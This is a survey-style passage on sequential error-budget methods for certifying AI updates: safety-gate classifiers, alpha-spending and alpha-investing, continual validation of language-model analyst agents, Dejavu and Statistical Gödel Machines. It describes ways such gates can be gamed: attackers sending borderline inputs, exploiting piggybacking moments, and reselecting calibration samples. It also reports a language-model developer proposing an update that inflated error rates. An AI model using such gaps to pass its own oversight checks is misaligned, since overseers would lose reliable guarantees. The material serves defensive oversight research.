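Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested 18 classifier configurations as gates. Most of the tests used a controller with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot past three obstacles. About 19 percent of random changes to a safe controller left it safe. A deep network classified all its training examples correctly, but on new examples over 200 steps, its average false acceptance rate was 0.26 and its true acceptance rate was 0.33. Another gate, which Scrivens retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42.

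All 18 configurations failed to keep the total error finite while allowing unlimited acceptances. Most ran at thresholds with a roughly constant false acceptance rate, so their total error had to grow without limit as they were used more. The same applies to the artificial data with a separation of 2, where the best classifier accepted 86 percent of safe changes and 18.5 percent of unsafe ones. The experiments show that the classifiers distinguished safe from unsafe changes poorly, but they do not test a gate that tightens its threshold on a schedule.

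The ball verifier accepted all 500 changes to the same controller with no false acceptances, but these changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones given to the classifiers. A gate that accepted every change would have had the same result. For changes as large as those given to the classifiers, the verifier would accept fewer than one in a million.

To move beyond a single ball, Scrivens used a chain of them. When the system reaches the edge of one ball, the operator checks the new parameters in full and builds the next ball around them. On a simulated robot arm, ten steps improved the average reward by 4.31 points with no false acceptances in any of five runs. After Scrivens added obstacles to the workspace, one of five runs produced six false acceptances in 400 checks. The radii of the balls depended on estimated values of L.

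The largest experiment applied the chain to fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The verifier accepted 158 of 200 training steps (79 percent) without a full check, and the other 42 each triggered one. Each full check used ten adversarial prompts, and the model passed every time. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 full checks and did not meet the safety criterion at the end. The share of steps that the verifier accepted barely changed, falling to 75.5 percent. Scrivens takes this as evidence that the mechanism works with any safety check, and describes the ten-prompt version as a test of the mechanism, not of production safety. The paper lists the lack of tests with adversarial changes as a limitation.

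## Can later decisions get more than a vanishing share?

Under alpha-spending, the millionth certificate gets the same tiny share however strong the earlier evidence was. Yao and colleagues find alpha-spending unconvincing for this reason. Its power, the probability of certifying a true claim, falls as the sequence goes on. Statisticians have developed two kinds of remedy. Some methods recover budget that earlier decisions did not need and keep the guarantee that no certificate will be false, while others weaken that guarantee.

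Both come from hypothesis testing. For a certified decision, the null hypothesis is that the certificate's claim is false, for example that the guessed class has a share of at most 0.75. The certifier rejects the null hypothesis and issues the certificate if the p-value is at or below α_k, so a wrong rejection means a false certificate. As with Holm's method, recovering budget works only for yes-or-no claims fixed in advance, not for certificates that report the largest radius the data support.

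### Passing on the level of an issued certificate

Online fallback starts from an ordinary schedule. Whenever the certifier issues a certificate, the operator adds that decision's level to the next decision's own share:

α_k = γ_k B + α_(k−1) if decision k − 1 got a certificate, and α_k = γ_k B otherwise.

With B = 0.06 and shares of 1/(k(k+1)), five decisions might go as follows:

| Decision | p-value | Level under alpha-spending | Level under online fallback |
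|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.030 (certify) | 0.030 (certify) |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.010 (abstain) | 0.010 + 0.030 = 0.040 (certify) |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.005 (abstain) | 0.005 + 0.040 = 0.045 (abstain) |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.003 (certify) | 0.003 (certify) |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.002 (abstain) | 0.002 + 0.003 = 0.005 (certify) |

Fallback issues four certificates, and alpha-spending issues two. The abstention at decision 3 uses up 0.045, three quarters of the total budget, so decision 4 starts again with only its own share.

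The lifetime guarantee still holds because it depends only on the sequence up to the first false certificate; once that error has broken it, later errors make no difference. All earlier certificates were true, so they used none of the error budget and their levels could pass to later decisions. The levels left behind at abstentions, plus the level of the first false certificate, therefore add up to at most B. Only false claims can produce an error, and each does so with probability at most its level, so the probability of ever making an error is at most B.

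Tian and Ramdas prove that the guarantee holds under any dependence between the p-values, and that fallback never certifies less than alpha-spending with the same shares. They also describe a general version in which the operator spreads a recovered level over several later decisions.

Unlike alpha-spending, fallback does not limit the expected number of errors to B. Suppose every claim is false and all the p-values are identical. If the first claim passes, the second has a higher level and passes too, and so do all the others. This happens with probability below B, but it produces an unlimited number of false certificates.

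Fallback usually gains little over alpha-spending because each abstention uses up the accumulated level. In simulations by Tian and Ramdas, fallback had almost the same power as alpha-spending when true claims were spread evenly through the sequence, and was noticeably better only when they were concentrated at the start. Robertson and colleagues call the improvements from online fallback and the online Šidák method "usually minor in practice, except for extreme cases".

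Fallback helps more when a classifier rarely abstains. If 99 percent of decisions end in a certificate, an average of 99 certificates come between a decision and the last abstention before it, so the decision's level is about 100 times its own share. With a lifetime budget of 0.001 and shares of 1/(k(k+1)), the millionth level rises from 10⁻¹⁵ to about 10⁻¹³. In the earlier example of certifying a share of 0.99, this reduces the number of noisy copies needed from 3,437 to about 2,980, while an equal split would need 2,062.

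### Adaptive spending, discarding and ADDIS

Tian and Ramdas trace the waste in alpha-spending to two sources. The operator spends budget on true claims, which cannot lead to false certificates, and spends the full level on false claims whose p-values are conservative, meaning that small values occur less often than the level allows. For example, if the true share is 0.60, the p-value for a claim that the share exceeds 0.75 is almost always close to 1.

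Their remedy is to move along the schedule only after certain p-values. Let t be the current position in the schedule, starting at 1:

| Method | Level of the next decision | When t increases by 1 | Suggested thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive spending | (1 − λ) γ_t B | p-value above λ | λ = 0.5 |
| Discarding | τ γ_t B | p-value at or below τ | τ = 0.5 |
| ADDIS-spending | (τ − λ) γ_t B | p-value above λ and at most τ | λ = 0.25, τ = 0.5 |

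In adaptive spending, the operator takes a p-value at or below λ as a sign that the claim is probably true and deducts nothing from the error budget, even if the certifier abstains. If the p-value is above λ, the operator deducts α_k/(1 − λ). A false claim has a p-value above λ with probability at least 1 − λ, so the average deduction for it is at least α_k, enough to cover its chance of being falsely certified. The deductions total at most B, so the expected number of false certificates is also at most B.

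In the example with five decisions, every p-value is below 0.5, so t stays at 1 and each level is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.015. Adaptive spending certifies decisions 1, 4 and 5, one fewer than fallback does. But the sixth decision again gets 0.015, compared with 0.0064 under fallback and 0.0014 under alpha-spending.

Discarding helps with conservative p-values. The operator skips any p-value above τ without using any of the error budget. To correct for this selection, the operator divides the remaining p-values by τ before testing, which is the same as multiplying the level by τ. With τ = 0.5 and evenly distributed p-values, this doubles the p-values and halves the number of tests, and the two effects cancel. If most false claims have p-values near 1, far fewer than half of the tests remain, which more than offsets the doubling.

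ADDIS-spending (short for "adaptive discarding") combines the two. With the suggested thresholds, only p-values between 0.25 and 0.5 count against the error budget. The drawback is that every level starts at a quarter of its value under alpha-spending.

The combination suits randomized smoothing because most images lie far enough from the required radius to give a p-value very close to 0 or 1. Suppose one image in 1,000 gives a p-value between 0.25 and 0.5. After a million decisions, t is only about 1,001. With B = 0.001 and shares of 1/(k(k+1)), the next level is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Meeting that level takes about 2,200 copies in the example above, close to the 2,062 needed with an equal split. The operator also doesn't need to forecast the number of decisions.

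An attacker could make t rise faster by sending borderline images, but only about a quarter of their p-values would fall between 0.25 and 0.5. Even if every image were borderline, the level for the millionth image would be around 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, still four times the level under alpha-spending.

### When the adaptive guarantees hold

Tian and Ramdas prove these guarantees when the p-values of false claims are independent of one another and of the p-values of true claims. Jankovic and colleagues note that a weaker condition is enough for adaptive spending. Whatever the earlier p-values were, the probability that a false claim's p-value is at or below any threshold x must be at most x. Smoothing with fresh noise for every query meets this condition.

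Discarding and ADDIS-spending also require uniformly conservative p-values, meaning that if a false claim's p-value is at or below τ, the chance that it is also at or below xτ is at most x. This holds for many standard one-sided tests. It also holds for a count of noisy copies if the operator chooses τ from the values the p-value can take.

The adaptive guarantee can fail when p-values are dependent. Suppose every claim is false and a shared fault makes the p-values fall at random, either all between 0 and 0.5 or all between 0.5 and 1, with equal probability. Each p-value is still evenly distributed between 0 and 1, so alpha-spending remains valid. But under adaptive spending with λ = 0.5, t never moves in the first case, so every decision keeps the same level and a false certificate eventually becomes certain. The lifetime error probability is therefore 50 percent, however small B is.

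If each p-value depends only on the few before it, Tian and Ramdas have the operator ignore the outcomes of those few tests and assume that each one moved t forward. For example, if images share noise within batches of 100, the operator uses results from earlier batches and assumes that every earlier test in the current batch moved t forward.

For unknown dependence, Jankovic and colleagues replace the yes-or-no comparison with λ by a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the claim is to be false. They compute it by drawing resamples smaller than the original sample, typically the square root of its size. As the sample grows, each weight settles at a constant, so the levels stop depending on chance results. The general guarantee is only asymptotic in the sample size, and it covers any finite number of tests but not an endless sequence. An operator who needs error levels of one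 in a billion would have to show separately that the approximation is accurate that far into the tail.

### How much power the adaptive methods add

Tian and Ramdas compared the methods on 1,000 tests of normally distributed data, with a total error of 0.2 and 2,000 repetitions. ADDIS-spending had clearly higher power than alpha-spending, adaptive spending and discarding in every setting. Its advantage grew as more claims were true and as the p-values of false claims became more conservative. Adaptive spending alone lost power when these p-values were very conservative, and discarding alone lost power when most claims were true.

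If half the claims are true and each true claim shifts the test statistic by four standard deviations, the formulas for the logarithmic schedule give alpha-spending about a 27 percent chance of certifying a true claim at the thousandth test. ADDIS-spending raises this to about 38 percent if the p-values of false claims are evenly distributed, and to about 58 percent if false claims shift the statistic by 1.5 standard deviations in the opposite direction.

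ADDIS-spending relies on the union bound, which is slightly wasteful when errors are independent. Fischer, Bofill Roig and Brannath (2024) remove this waste in *An Exhaustive ADDIS Principle for Online FWER Control*. They multiply each deduction from the budget by 1 − A, where A is the budget still available, provided that λ is at least τA. They prove that no other procedure with the same lifetime guarantee can enlarge the set of outcomes in which at least one claim passes.

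The gain in practice was small. In simulations with 1,000 tests and a total error of 0.2, power rose by 0.01 to 0.02. On 5,000 p-values from the mouse genetics project, the best version accepted three more claims than the method it improves at a total error of 0.05, and 25 more at 0.4. With a lifetime budget of 0.001, it would reduce the amount each decision uses from the budget by at most 0.1 percent.

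None of these methods can guarantee a fixed level forever. With the adaptive methods, the levels fall more slowly on favourable sequences, but they still have to approach zero if borderline false claims keep arriving.

### Allowing a few false certificates

An operator could instead promise fewer than k false certificates, except with probability at most B. Tian and Ramdas point out that a method limiting the expected number of errors can then use a total error budget of kB instead of B. By Markov's inequality, if the expected number of errors is at most kB, the probability of k or more is at most B. The larger budget works for alpha-spending and ADDIS-spending but not for fallback.

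If the operator of a million-decision deployment tolerates up to nine false certificates and keeps B at 0.001, then k is 10 and the level for each decision rises from one in a billion to one in 100 million. This reduces the number of copies needed per image only from 2,062 to 1,833.

With fresh noise, the number of false certificates follows at worst roughly a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events. A Poisson count with an average of 2.96 has a 0.001 probability of reaching ten, so the levels can add up to 2.96 instead of 0.01. Each decision then gets a level of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ and needs about 1,270 copies.

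A limit on the expected number of false certificates is simpler still, because the levels only have to add up to no more than that limit. If the limit is one, a million decisions can each have a level of one in a million. But over an unlimited lifetime the levels must still have a finite sum, so they again shrink towards zero.

### Limiting the false share of certificates

The operator can keep later levels from vanishing by letting the number of permitted errors grow with the number of certificates. Let V be the number of false certificates so far and R the number issued. The false discovery rate is the expected value of V/R, counted as zero when R is zero. If the operator limits this rate to 0.001, a deployment that issues a million certificates can issue about 1,000 false ones. A fixed error level does not limit the share of certificates that are false in this way.

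Robertson and colleagues describe two variants. The marginal false discovery rate divides the expected number of false certificates by the expected number issued. It is easier to control but can hide bad outcomes. Suppose half of all deployments issue one false certificate each and the other half issue 999 true ones each. The false discovery rate is 50 percent, but the marginal rate is 0.5/500, or 0.1 percent. The false discovery exceedance is stricter because it limits the probability that the false share ever reaches a chosen threshold.

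Over an unlimited lifetime, the promises compare as follows:

| Promise | False certificates permitted | Can late decisions keep a fixed level? |
|---|---|---|
| None, except with probability B | None | Not if borderline false claims keep arriving |
| Fewer than k, except with probability B | k − 1 | Not if borderline false claims keep arriving |
| At most E on average | E on average | Not if borderline false claims keep arriving |
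| At most a share q of certificates on average | No fixed limit | Yes, as long as the certifier keeps issuing true certificates |

If every claim is false, issuing any certificate makes the false share of certificates 100 percent. The false discovery rate then equals the lifetime error probability, so a bound on the false discovery rate is as strict as the same bound on the probability of ever making an error.

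### Earning budget back with alpha-investing

In Foster and Stine's alpha-investing, the operator keeps a balance W, called alpha-wealth, and stakes an amount φ of it on each decision, which is made at level φ/(1 + φ). The balance falls by φ if the certifier abstains and rises by q if it issues a certificate.

Suppose q = 0.05 and the starting balance is 0.04. A stake of 0.02 gives the first decision a level of about 0.0196. If the certifier issues a certificate, the balance rises to 0.09. A stake of 0.045 then gives the second decision a level of about 0.043. If the certifier then abstains, the balance falls to 0.045.

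To see why the method works, consider the quantity V + W − qR. When the certifier issues a true certificate, W rises by q and qR rises by the same amount, so the quantity stays the same. When it abstains, the quantity falls by φ. A false certificate raises it by 1, but a false claim gets a certificate with probability at most φ/(1 + φ). The expected increase is therefore at most φ/(1 + φ), and the expected decrease from an abstention, φ × 1/(1 + φ), is at least as large. The quantity never rises on average, and since W is never negative,

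expected V ≤ q × expected R + starting balance.

The expected number of false certificates is thus at most q times the expected number issued, plus a small constant. The argument works only if each error level holds given the past, which fresh noise ensures.

A long run of certificates can build up a large balance. With q = 0.001, a thousand certificates at negligible stakes raise the balance to about 1, and the operator could then stake all of it on one decision at a level of one half. Robertson and colleagues call this piggybacking, because later tests benefit from the success of earlier ones. The false share can rise sharply for a while even though the overall rate stays within its limit. An attacker could wait for such a moment and exploit it, so an operator may want to cap the level of any single decision.

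The reverse problem is alpha-death, in which the balance runs down to almost nothing. If the operator stakes half the balance each time and the certifier abstains 20 times in a row, only about a millionth of it remains. One remedy is to give recent certificates more weight than old ones and let the operator stop testing for a while.

Later methods improve on the original rule, which controls only the marginal false discovery rate. One of them, LORD++, controls the false discovery rate itself if the p-values are independent. Each certificate after the first adds q to the error budget, and the operator spreads that q over the following decisions on a schedule that restarts with each certificate. If 90 percent of decisions end in a certificate, the test levels settle at about 0.9q. With q = 0.001, certifying a share of 0.99 takes about 700 copies per image, however many decisions follow. An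 equal split over a million decisions needs about three times as many copies to promise no errors.

Robertson and colleagues compared the methods at a limit of 0.05 on 172,328 p-values from the mouse project. Alpha-spending detected 795 genetic effects, a version of alpha-investing detected 9,906, and LORD++ detected 8,517. But the p-values are not independent, and nobody knows how many of these findings are false. The advantage over alpha-spending can also disappear in a short sequence. In a prostate cancer trial with seven treatments out of a planned maximum of 20, an equal split accepted one treatment and LORD++ accepted none.

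Recent work relaxes the independence condition with e-values, nonnegative measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the claim is false. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) credits Xu and Ramdas (2024) with starting this approach, and *SCORE* (2026) uses it to avoid restrictive assumptions about dependence.

In a simple version, the certifier issues a certificate when the e-value reaches 1/α_k. The level α_k is qγ_k multiplied by one plus the number of certificates so far. A false certificate at decision k then adds at most qγ_k to the expected false share, no matter how the errors depend on one another. With the logarithmic schedule, q = 0.001 and 900,000 earlier certificates, the level at the millionth decision is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The levels still fall very slowly. But an e-value of 1/α is usually harder to obtain than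 a p-value of α.

Operators who later learn whether a certificate was true can use that information too. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) controls the marginal rate using this feedback. If the feedback arrives d decisions late, the method divides the decisions into d + 1 interleaved sequences and gives each a limit of q/(d + 1). This option suits claims that a label is correct rather than smoothing certificates, which nobody can check exactly.

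### A simulation of 24 audits

deVadoss compared three budget rules for an AI system that a regulator withdraws and readmits 24 times. Each time, an auditor tests the current policy on 400 cases and certifies it only if the evidence shows a failure rate below 5 percent. A policy is acceptable with probability 0.7, and then fails on 2 percent of cases. Unacceptable policies fail on exactly 5 percent in the boundary case and on 8 percent in the well-separated case. deVadoss ran 5,000 sequences with a total or fixed error level of 0.05, depending on the rule:

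| Rule | Boundary: sequences with a false certificate | Boundary: marginal false discovery rate | Boundary: acceptable policies certified | Separated: sequences with a false certificate | Separated: acceptable policies certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1.0% | 0.3% | 21% | 0.00% | 21% |
| Fixed level | 23% | 1.6% | 94% | 0.02% | 94% |
| Alpha-investing | 34% | 2.7% | 92% | 0.08% | 92% |

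Halving certifies so little because its requirement soon becomes almost impossible to meet. At the fifteenth audit the level is 0.0000015, so a policy passes only if it fails at most two of 400 cases. An acceptable policy averages eight failures and has two or fewer only about 1.3 percent of the time.

In the well-separated case, errors almost disappear under every rule because a policy that fails on 8 percent of cases rarely looks good enough to pass. deVadoss had planned only this case, but it could not show how errors accumulate, so he added the boundary case after the first run. All the data are synthetic. He describes the results as "a trade, not a ranking" because halving and alpha-investing control different error rates.

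The fixed level did slightly better than alpha-investing on all three measures in the boundary case, but this advantage depends on most policies being acceptable. With a fixed level of 0.05, a boundary policy passes about 3.6 percent of the time. If only 5 percent of policies were acceptable and the rest were at the boundary, about 42 percent of the certificates would be false. Alpha-investing would keep the marginal rate at or below 5 percent, but its balance would soon run low and it would certify few policies of either kind.

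## How is the budget spent when the classifier is updated and recertified?

In deVadoss's simulation, each of the 24 audits covered a whole system, which could then answer any number of queries before the next audit. A calibration test works the same way if the operator deploys a classifier only when the bound on its error rate ε is within a fixed limit. The operator spends the failure probability δ once for a frozen classifier and again for each new version, because each version needs a new test whose bound can also be false.

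The operator divides the budget among certification attempts, not user queries. Attempt k can produce one certificate that the new version's error rate is within the limit. The certificate's error level, α_k, is the test's calibration failure probability. The schedules for individual decisions still apply, with k counting attempts.

The budget lasts much longer if it is spent on certification attempts rather than on queries. If a service answers a million queries a day and the operator recertifies it every month for ten years, there are more than 3.6 billion queries but only 120 attempts. With a budget of 0.05 and a share of 1/(k(k+1)) for the kth attempt, the last attempt has a level of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. At that level, a test on 10,000 examples without an error gives an upper bound on ε of 0.0013, compared with 0.0003 for a single test at a level of 0.05. Lowering the bound to 0.0003 again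 would take about 42,000 error-free examples.

### What the lifetime guarantee covers

The operator promises never to deploy a version whose error rate is above the limit, which is weaker than promising never to make an error. If the limit is 0.1 percent, the service could give 1,000 wrong answers a day for ten years without breaking the promise.

The guarantee still depends on dividing the error budget among the certificates. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a question-answering service with 100 independent certificates, one after each upgrade. It puts the probability of at least one false certificate at 99.4 percent if each has a level of 0.05, and at about 4.9 percent if they share a total of 0.05.

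### What counts as an attempt

Dubey and Huo count every test against the error budget, even if the operator discards the certificate. Otherwise the operator could draw one calibration sample after another for the same version and keep the most favourable result. With 20 independent samples at a level of 0.05, the probability that at least one gives a false bound is 64 percent, and the operator would keep a bound that is too low because it looks favourable.

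Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use the same rule for systems that modify themselves. They count every confirmation test the system opens and reserve each test's significance level before anyone sees the data. An interrupted test still uses up its level, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

Comparing candidate versions on development data uses none of the error budget, which covers only the later certification test on new data. A developer can therefore compare hundreds of versions and submit only the best. If the developer chooses among candidates using the certification data, each candidate needs its own share of the budget.

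### Continual validation

Sun and colleagues designed continual validation for the AI analysts mentioned earlier, language-model agents that run statistical tests. For each study, the agent rejects the null hypothesis, retains it or defers to a human. A Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, for example by concluding that two drug products are equivalent when they are not. They aim to keep the probability of this error at or below 0.05 in every study, whichever version of the agent is in use.

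A human developer or the agent itself may propose any change. For the k-th proposal, the validator takes these steps:

1. It freezes the new version, including its model, prompts, tools, code, thresholds and memory.
2. It sets the level α_k = 6(B − B₀)/(π²k²). The lifetime budget B is 0.005, and B₀ = 0.001 is a reserve for errors in the known bounds on a reference analysis.
3. It simulates new datasets in which the null hypothesis is true, under a range of conditions called null scenarios. One scenario has 36 volunteers, a 10 percent dropout rate and a true drug ratio exactly at the edge of the permitted range.
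4. It runs the new version and the reference analysis, a standard statistical test, on the same datasets.
5. It computes an upper bound on the new version's error rate in each scenario. If every bound is at most 0.0452, it deploys the version. Otherwise the current version stays in use.

A refused proposal uses up its level like any other. The first proposal has a level of 0.0024, the tenth 0.000024 and the thousandth about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹.

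For each scenario, the validator computes two upper bounds on the new version's error rate and uses the smaller. The first is the Clopper-Pearson bound from the new version's rejections, at level α_k/2. The second takes the known limit on the reference analysis's error rate, adds an upper bound on how often only the new version rejects, and subtracts a lower bound on how often only the reference rejects, each at level α_k/4. The second bound is tighter if the new version and the reference mostly agree, since only their disagreements add uncertainty.

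The validator can use the full α_k for each scenario instead of dividing it among them. If a version's error rate is above the limit in some scenario, the version can pass only if the bound for that scenario is false. This happens with probability at most α_k, however many other scenarios the version has to pass.

The order of the steps matters because developers learn from earlier refusals. The validator freezes the version before simulating the data, so nobody can adapt the version to that data. Sun and colleagues prove that the probability of ever deploying a version above 0.0452 in its tested scenarios is at most 0.005, regardless of who proposes the updates or how many there are.

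The limit of 0.0452 allows for the chance that a bad version passes recertification. At worst, this happens with probability 0.005, and the bad version then rejects every true null hypothesis. The overall probability of a Type I error in a given study is then 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0452, or about 0.05. Among 1,000 studies with a true null hypothesis, the agent could still make about 50 false claims on average.

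### How the simulation cost grows

A good version also has to pass. Let ℓ be the limit of 0.0452 and γ the margin by which the version's true error rate is below it. Unless there are very many scenarios, Sun and colleagues show that the version passes with high probability if the number of datasets per scenario is at least

(8ℓ/γ²) ln(2/α_k).

For a version with a true error rate of 0.03, this is about 10,500 datasets for the first attempt, 17,700 for the tenth and 32,000 for the thousandth. The number grows with the logarithm of k, as the number of noisy copies does in smoothing. Halving the margin multiplies the requirement by four, more than the increase from the first attempt to the thousandth.

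Assuming the reference analysis has an error rate of at most 0.03, about 490 datasets are enough at the first attempt and 1,400 at the thousandth if the new version rejects only where the reference does.

Some updates don't need a new attempt. If the agent can follow only a fixed set of analysis paths, the validator can test the rule "reject if any permitted path rejects". The agent's error rate cannot exceed that of this rule, whichever path the language model chooses. The developer can then replace the model or edit its prompts without using more of the budget, as long as the permitted paths stay the same.

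### Results for two AI analysts

Sun and colleagues tested continual validation on two agents. One used simulated studies with volunteers to decide whether two drug products deliver the active substance in the same way. The other analysed 14-day A/B tests of new features in a shopping application. For both agents, the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed one update per round. They ran each method 20 times, with ten rounds per run.

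The experiment compared continual validation with four alternatives. "No validation" deployed every update. The improvement test deployed an update if there was good evidence that it increased power. The fixed benchmark tested every update on the same stored studies. Learn then Test checked a prepared list of configurations once, before the first update.

| Method | Drug studies: runs that deployed a version with an error rate above 0.05 | A/B tests: runs that deployed a version with an error rate above 0.05 |
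|---|---|---|
| No validation | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Improvement test | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Fixed benchmark | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Learn then Test | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Continual validation | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With continual validation, error rates were at most 0.045 in the drug studies and 0.044 in the A/B tests, compared with up to 0.098 and 0.183 without validation. The improvement test had the highest error rate in the A/B tests, up to 0.817, because changes that lead to more rejections raise both power and the error rate.

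To measure how much the caution reduced power, the experiment included an oracle that deployed an update only if separate simulations showed an error rate within the limit and higher power than the current version. Continual validation kept 82 percent of the oracle's power in the drug studies and 96 percent in the A/B tests. Learn then Test kept 52 and 80 percent, respectively, because it could not approve rules that the developer invented later.

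The fixed benchmark did slightly better than continual validation in the A/B tests, with 98 percent of the oracle's power and no version above the 0.05 limit. All six updates that would have exceeded the limit happened to do so in scenarios the benchmark included. In the drug studies, harmful updates exceeded the limit in scenarios the benchmark did not include, so it missed them.

Continual validation rejected 30 updates in the A/B tests. Twenty-eight had error rates above 0.0452, and the other two had rates just below it. In one run, the developer proposed checking the data every day, which raised the error rate to 0.17. After that update was rejected, it proposed a rule that launched early only when the p-value was very small and used a stricter threshold on day 14. The final version in that run had an error rate of 0.043.

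### Dejavu: testing a replacement before it acts

Tangri and Calliess address a harder case, in which the operator cannot simulate the test data reliably. The simulation used to train a new robot controller may be wrong, and running that controller in the real environment could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. Their method, Dejavu, evaluates the new controller using only data from the one already in use.

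Dejavu uses importance sampling to estimate a candidate controller's costs from recorded runs of the current one. If the current controller takes a certain action in a certain state with probability 0.2, and the candidate would take it with probability 0.3, the action gets a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. Multiplying these weights along a run and applying them to its costs gives an estimate that is correct on average, even though the candidate has never acted. Dejavu caps the product of the weights to keep the estimate bounded, and the guarantee assumes that the product before capping never exceeds the cap.

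The operator then tests whether the candidate's expected cost is within the limit. The test is a bet against the claim that it is not:

1. The capital starts at 1.
2. For each recorded run, let Y be the weighted cost and m the limit, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The capital is multiplied by 1 + λ(m − Y), where the test chooses the stake λ before it uses that run.
3. If the capital reaches 1/α_k, Dejavu promotes the candidate, which replaces the current controller.
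4. If the test reaches its data limit first, or if success within that limit looks unlikely, Dejavu refuses the candidate.

If the candidate's true average cost is above the limit, the capital cannot grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α_k is then at most α_k. Because this bound covers all times at once, the test is anytime-valid, and the operator can check after every batch of runs and stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. Continual validation doesn't allow this, because its exact bounds require the validator to simulate all the planned datasets before deciding.

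### How Dejavu passes its budget on

Dejavu groups tests into streams. All tests in a stream use data from the same controller, and each promotion starts a new stream. Counting from zero, stream k gets 1/((k+1)(k+2)) of the budget. The first test in a stream gets part of this share, and the rest is reserved for later tests in case of refusals. After a promotion, the first test of the next stream also receives the level of the test that passed, as in online fallback.

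With the total of 0.075 from the experiments, the levels depend on the results as follows:

| Test | If every earlier test ended in promotion | If every earlier test ended in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0188 | 0.0188 |
| 2nd | 0.0271 | 0.0094 |
| 3rd | 0.0318 | 0.0031 |
| 10th | 0.0419 | 0.0002 |

The level rises towards 0.048, instead of shrinking to zero, as long as every test ends in a promotion. During a run of refusals, it falls roughly as the inverse square of the number of tests.

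After a refusal, Dejavu saves data by testing the next candidate on the runs already recorded. Because it reuses runs, it fixes all the levels in a stream before collecting any runs. Nobody may use those runs, or the results of tests on them, to train or choose a later candidate in the same stream.

The expected number of runs needed for a promotion grows in proportion to ln(1/α_k). After nine refusals, the tenth test therefore needs about twice as many runs as the first, other things being equal. The gap between the candidate's cost and the limit usually matters more. When the weighted costs vary widely, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

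A poor simulation does not invalidate the guarantee, but it may produce candidates with little or no gap, which would slow or stop promotions.

### Dejavu's results in three simulated environments

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that must reach a goal while avoiding 16 hazard regions, and a character crossing a frozen lake on a four-by-four grid. In each case, the "real" environment was also a simulation, and the training simulation was deliberately too optimistic. They ran each method with 20 random seeds.

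The budget included 0.075 for later promotions and 0.025 for the possibility that the initial controller was already above the cost limit. The operator needs the 0.025 because every test relies on data from a controller that is already running.

Dejavu kept its deployed controllers within its lifetime guarantee in all three environments and earned more reward than the other safe methods. High-confidence policy improvement, an older method that also tests each candidate, was safe but made almost no progress. SPiDR, which trains cautiously in simulation and deploys without a test, was also safe but earned less and needed separate tuning for each environment. Constrained policy optimization, which learns directly in the real environment, earned the most but often deployed controllers that exceeded the cost limit.

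A controller that passes the test can still enter a hazard region, because the guarantee limits only its expected cost over a run.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to find for systems that learn from data, so Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test on new data. The k-th test has level B/(k(k+1)), so the probability of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement is at most B.

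This promise is stricter than a limit on the error rate, because a change with no effect also counts as a mistake. In simulations with a budget of 0.05 divided over 40 rounds of proposals, between 0.15 and 0.20 percent of sequences contained a mistake, compared with between 3.35 and 3.95 percent when every test used a fixed level of 0.05. But at least 98.7 percent of the reduction came from sequences whose only mistakes were changes with no effect. The divided budget prevented almost no harmful changes, required more testing, and led to worse final performance. In one setting, the system adopted an average of 5.03 useful changes with the divided budget and 5.36 with the fixed level.

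At the tenth attempt, the level has fallen to 0.00045. With up to 512 observations, the test then accepts a change with a gain of 0.10 only 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 28.7 percent at a level of 0.05. Part of this loss of power comes from how the test places its bets, but no test could exceed 14.6 percent at a level of 0.00045 with the same observations. Wu and colleagues also prove a limit similar to Scrivens's on the expected number of accepted changes, for tests in which the strength of the evidence is bounded.

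In a second experiment, the system chose settings for a numerical integration program. When it adopted changes after a quick check of eight examples, 76.5 percent of 2,000 sequences contained a change that was not an improvement. No sequence did under either the divided budget or a fixed level of 0.05, and the fixed level needed fewer evaluations than the divided budget.

The current version of the paper includes one short run with a real image classifier, trained on 100 classes of ImageNet. At the first attempt, with a level of 0.025, the new version was 11.9 percentage points more accurate on 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images, and the system adopted it. At the second, with a level of 0.0083, only the old version was right on 405 draws and only the new one was right on 401, so the system kept the old version. A fixed level of 0.05 would have given the same two decisions.

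Wu and colleagues now describe their earlier learning results as exploratory. They had reported a gain of 5.51 points on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, but a matched comparison gives a gain of 1.54 points.

### Refreshing a question-answering service

Dubey and Huo combine recertification with continuous monitoring. Their service uses a conformal threshold to determine a set of possible answers, and a miss occurs when the set doesn't contain the correct one. For each new configuration, the operator draws new labelled questions, sets the threshold and computes the allowance, which is an upper bound on the miss rate.

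The allowance grows as the error levels shrink. With a target miss rate of 0.10, 100 questions per attempt and an error level of 0.025 × 6/(π²k²) for attempt k, the allowance is about 0.17 at the first attempt and 0.29 at the hundredth. A larger calibration sample would reduce it.

After deployment, a monitor runs a betting test for whether misses exceed the allowance and raises an alarm when the test's capital is large enough. The capital carries over from one configuration to the next. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of two budgets, one for the bets and one for the certificates. The certificates need a budget because an allowance that is too low by chance can trigger an alarm even though nothing has changed.

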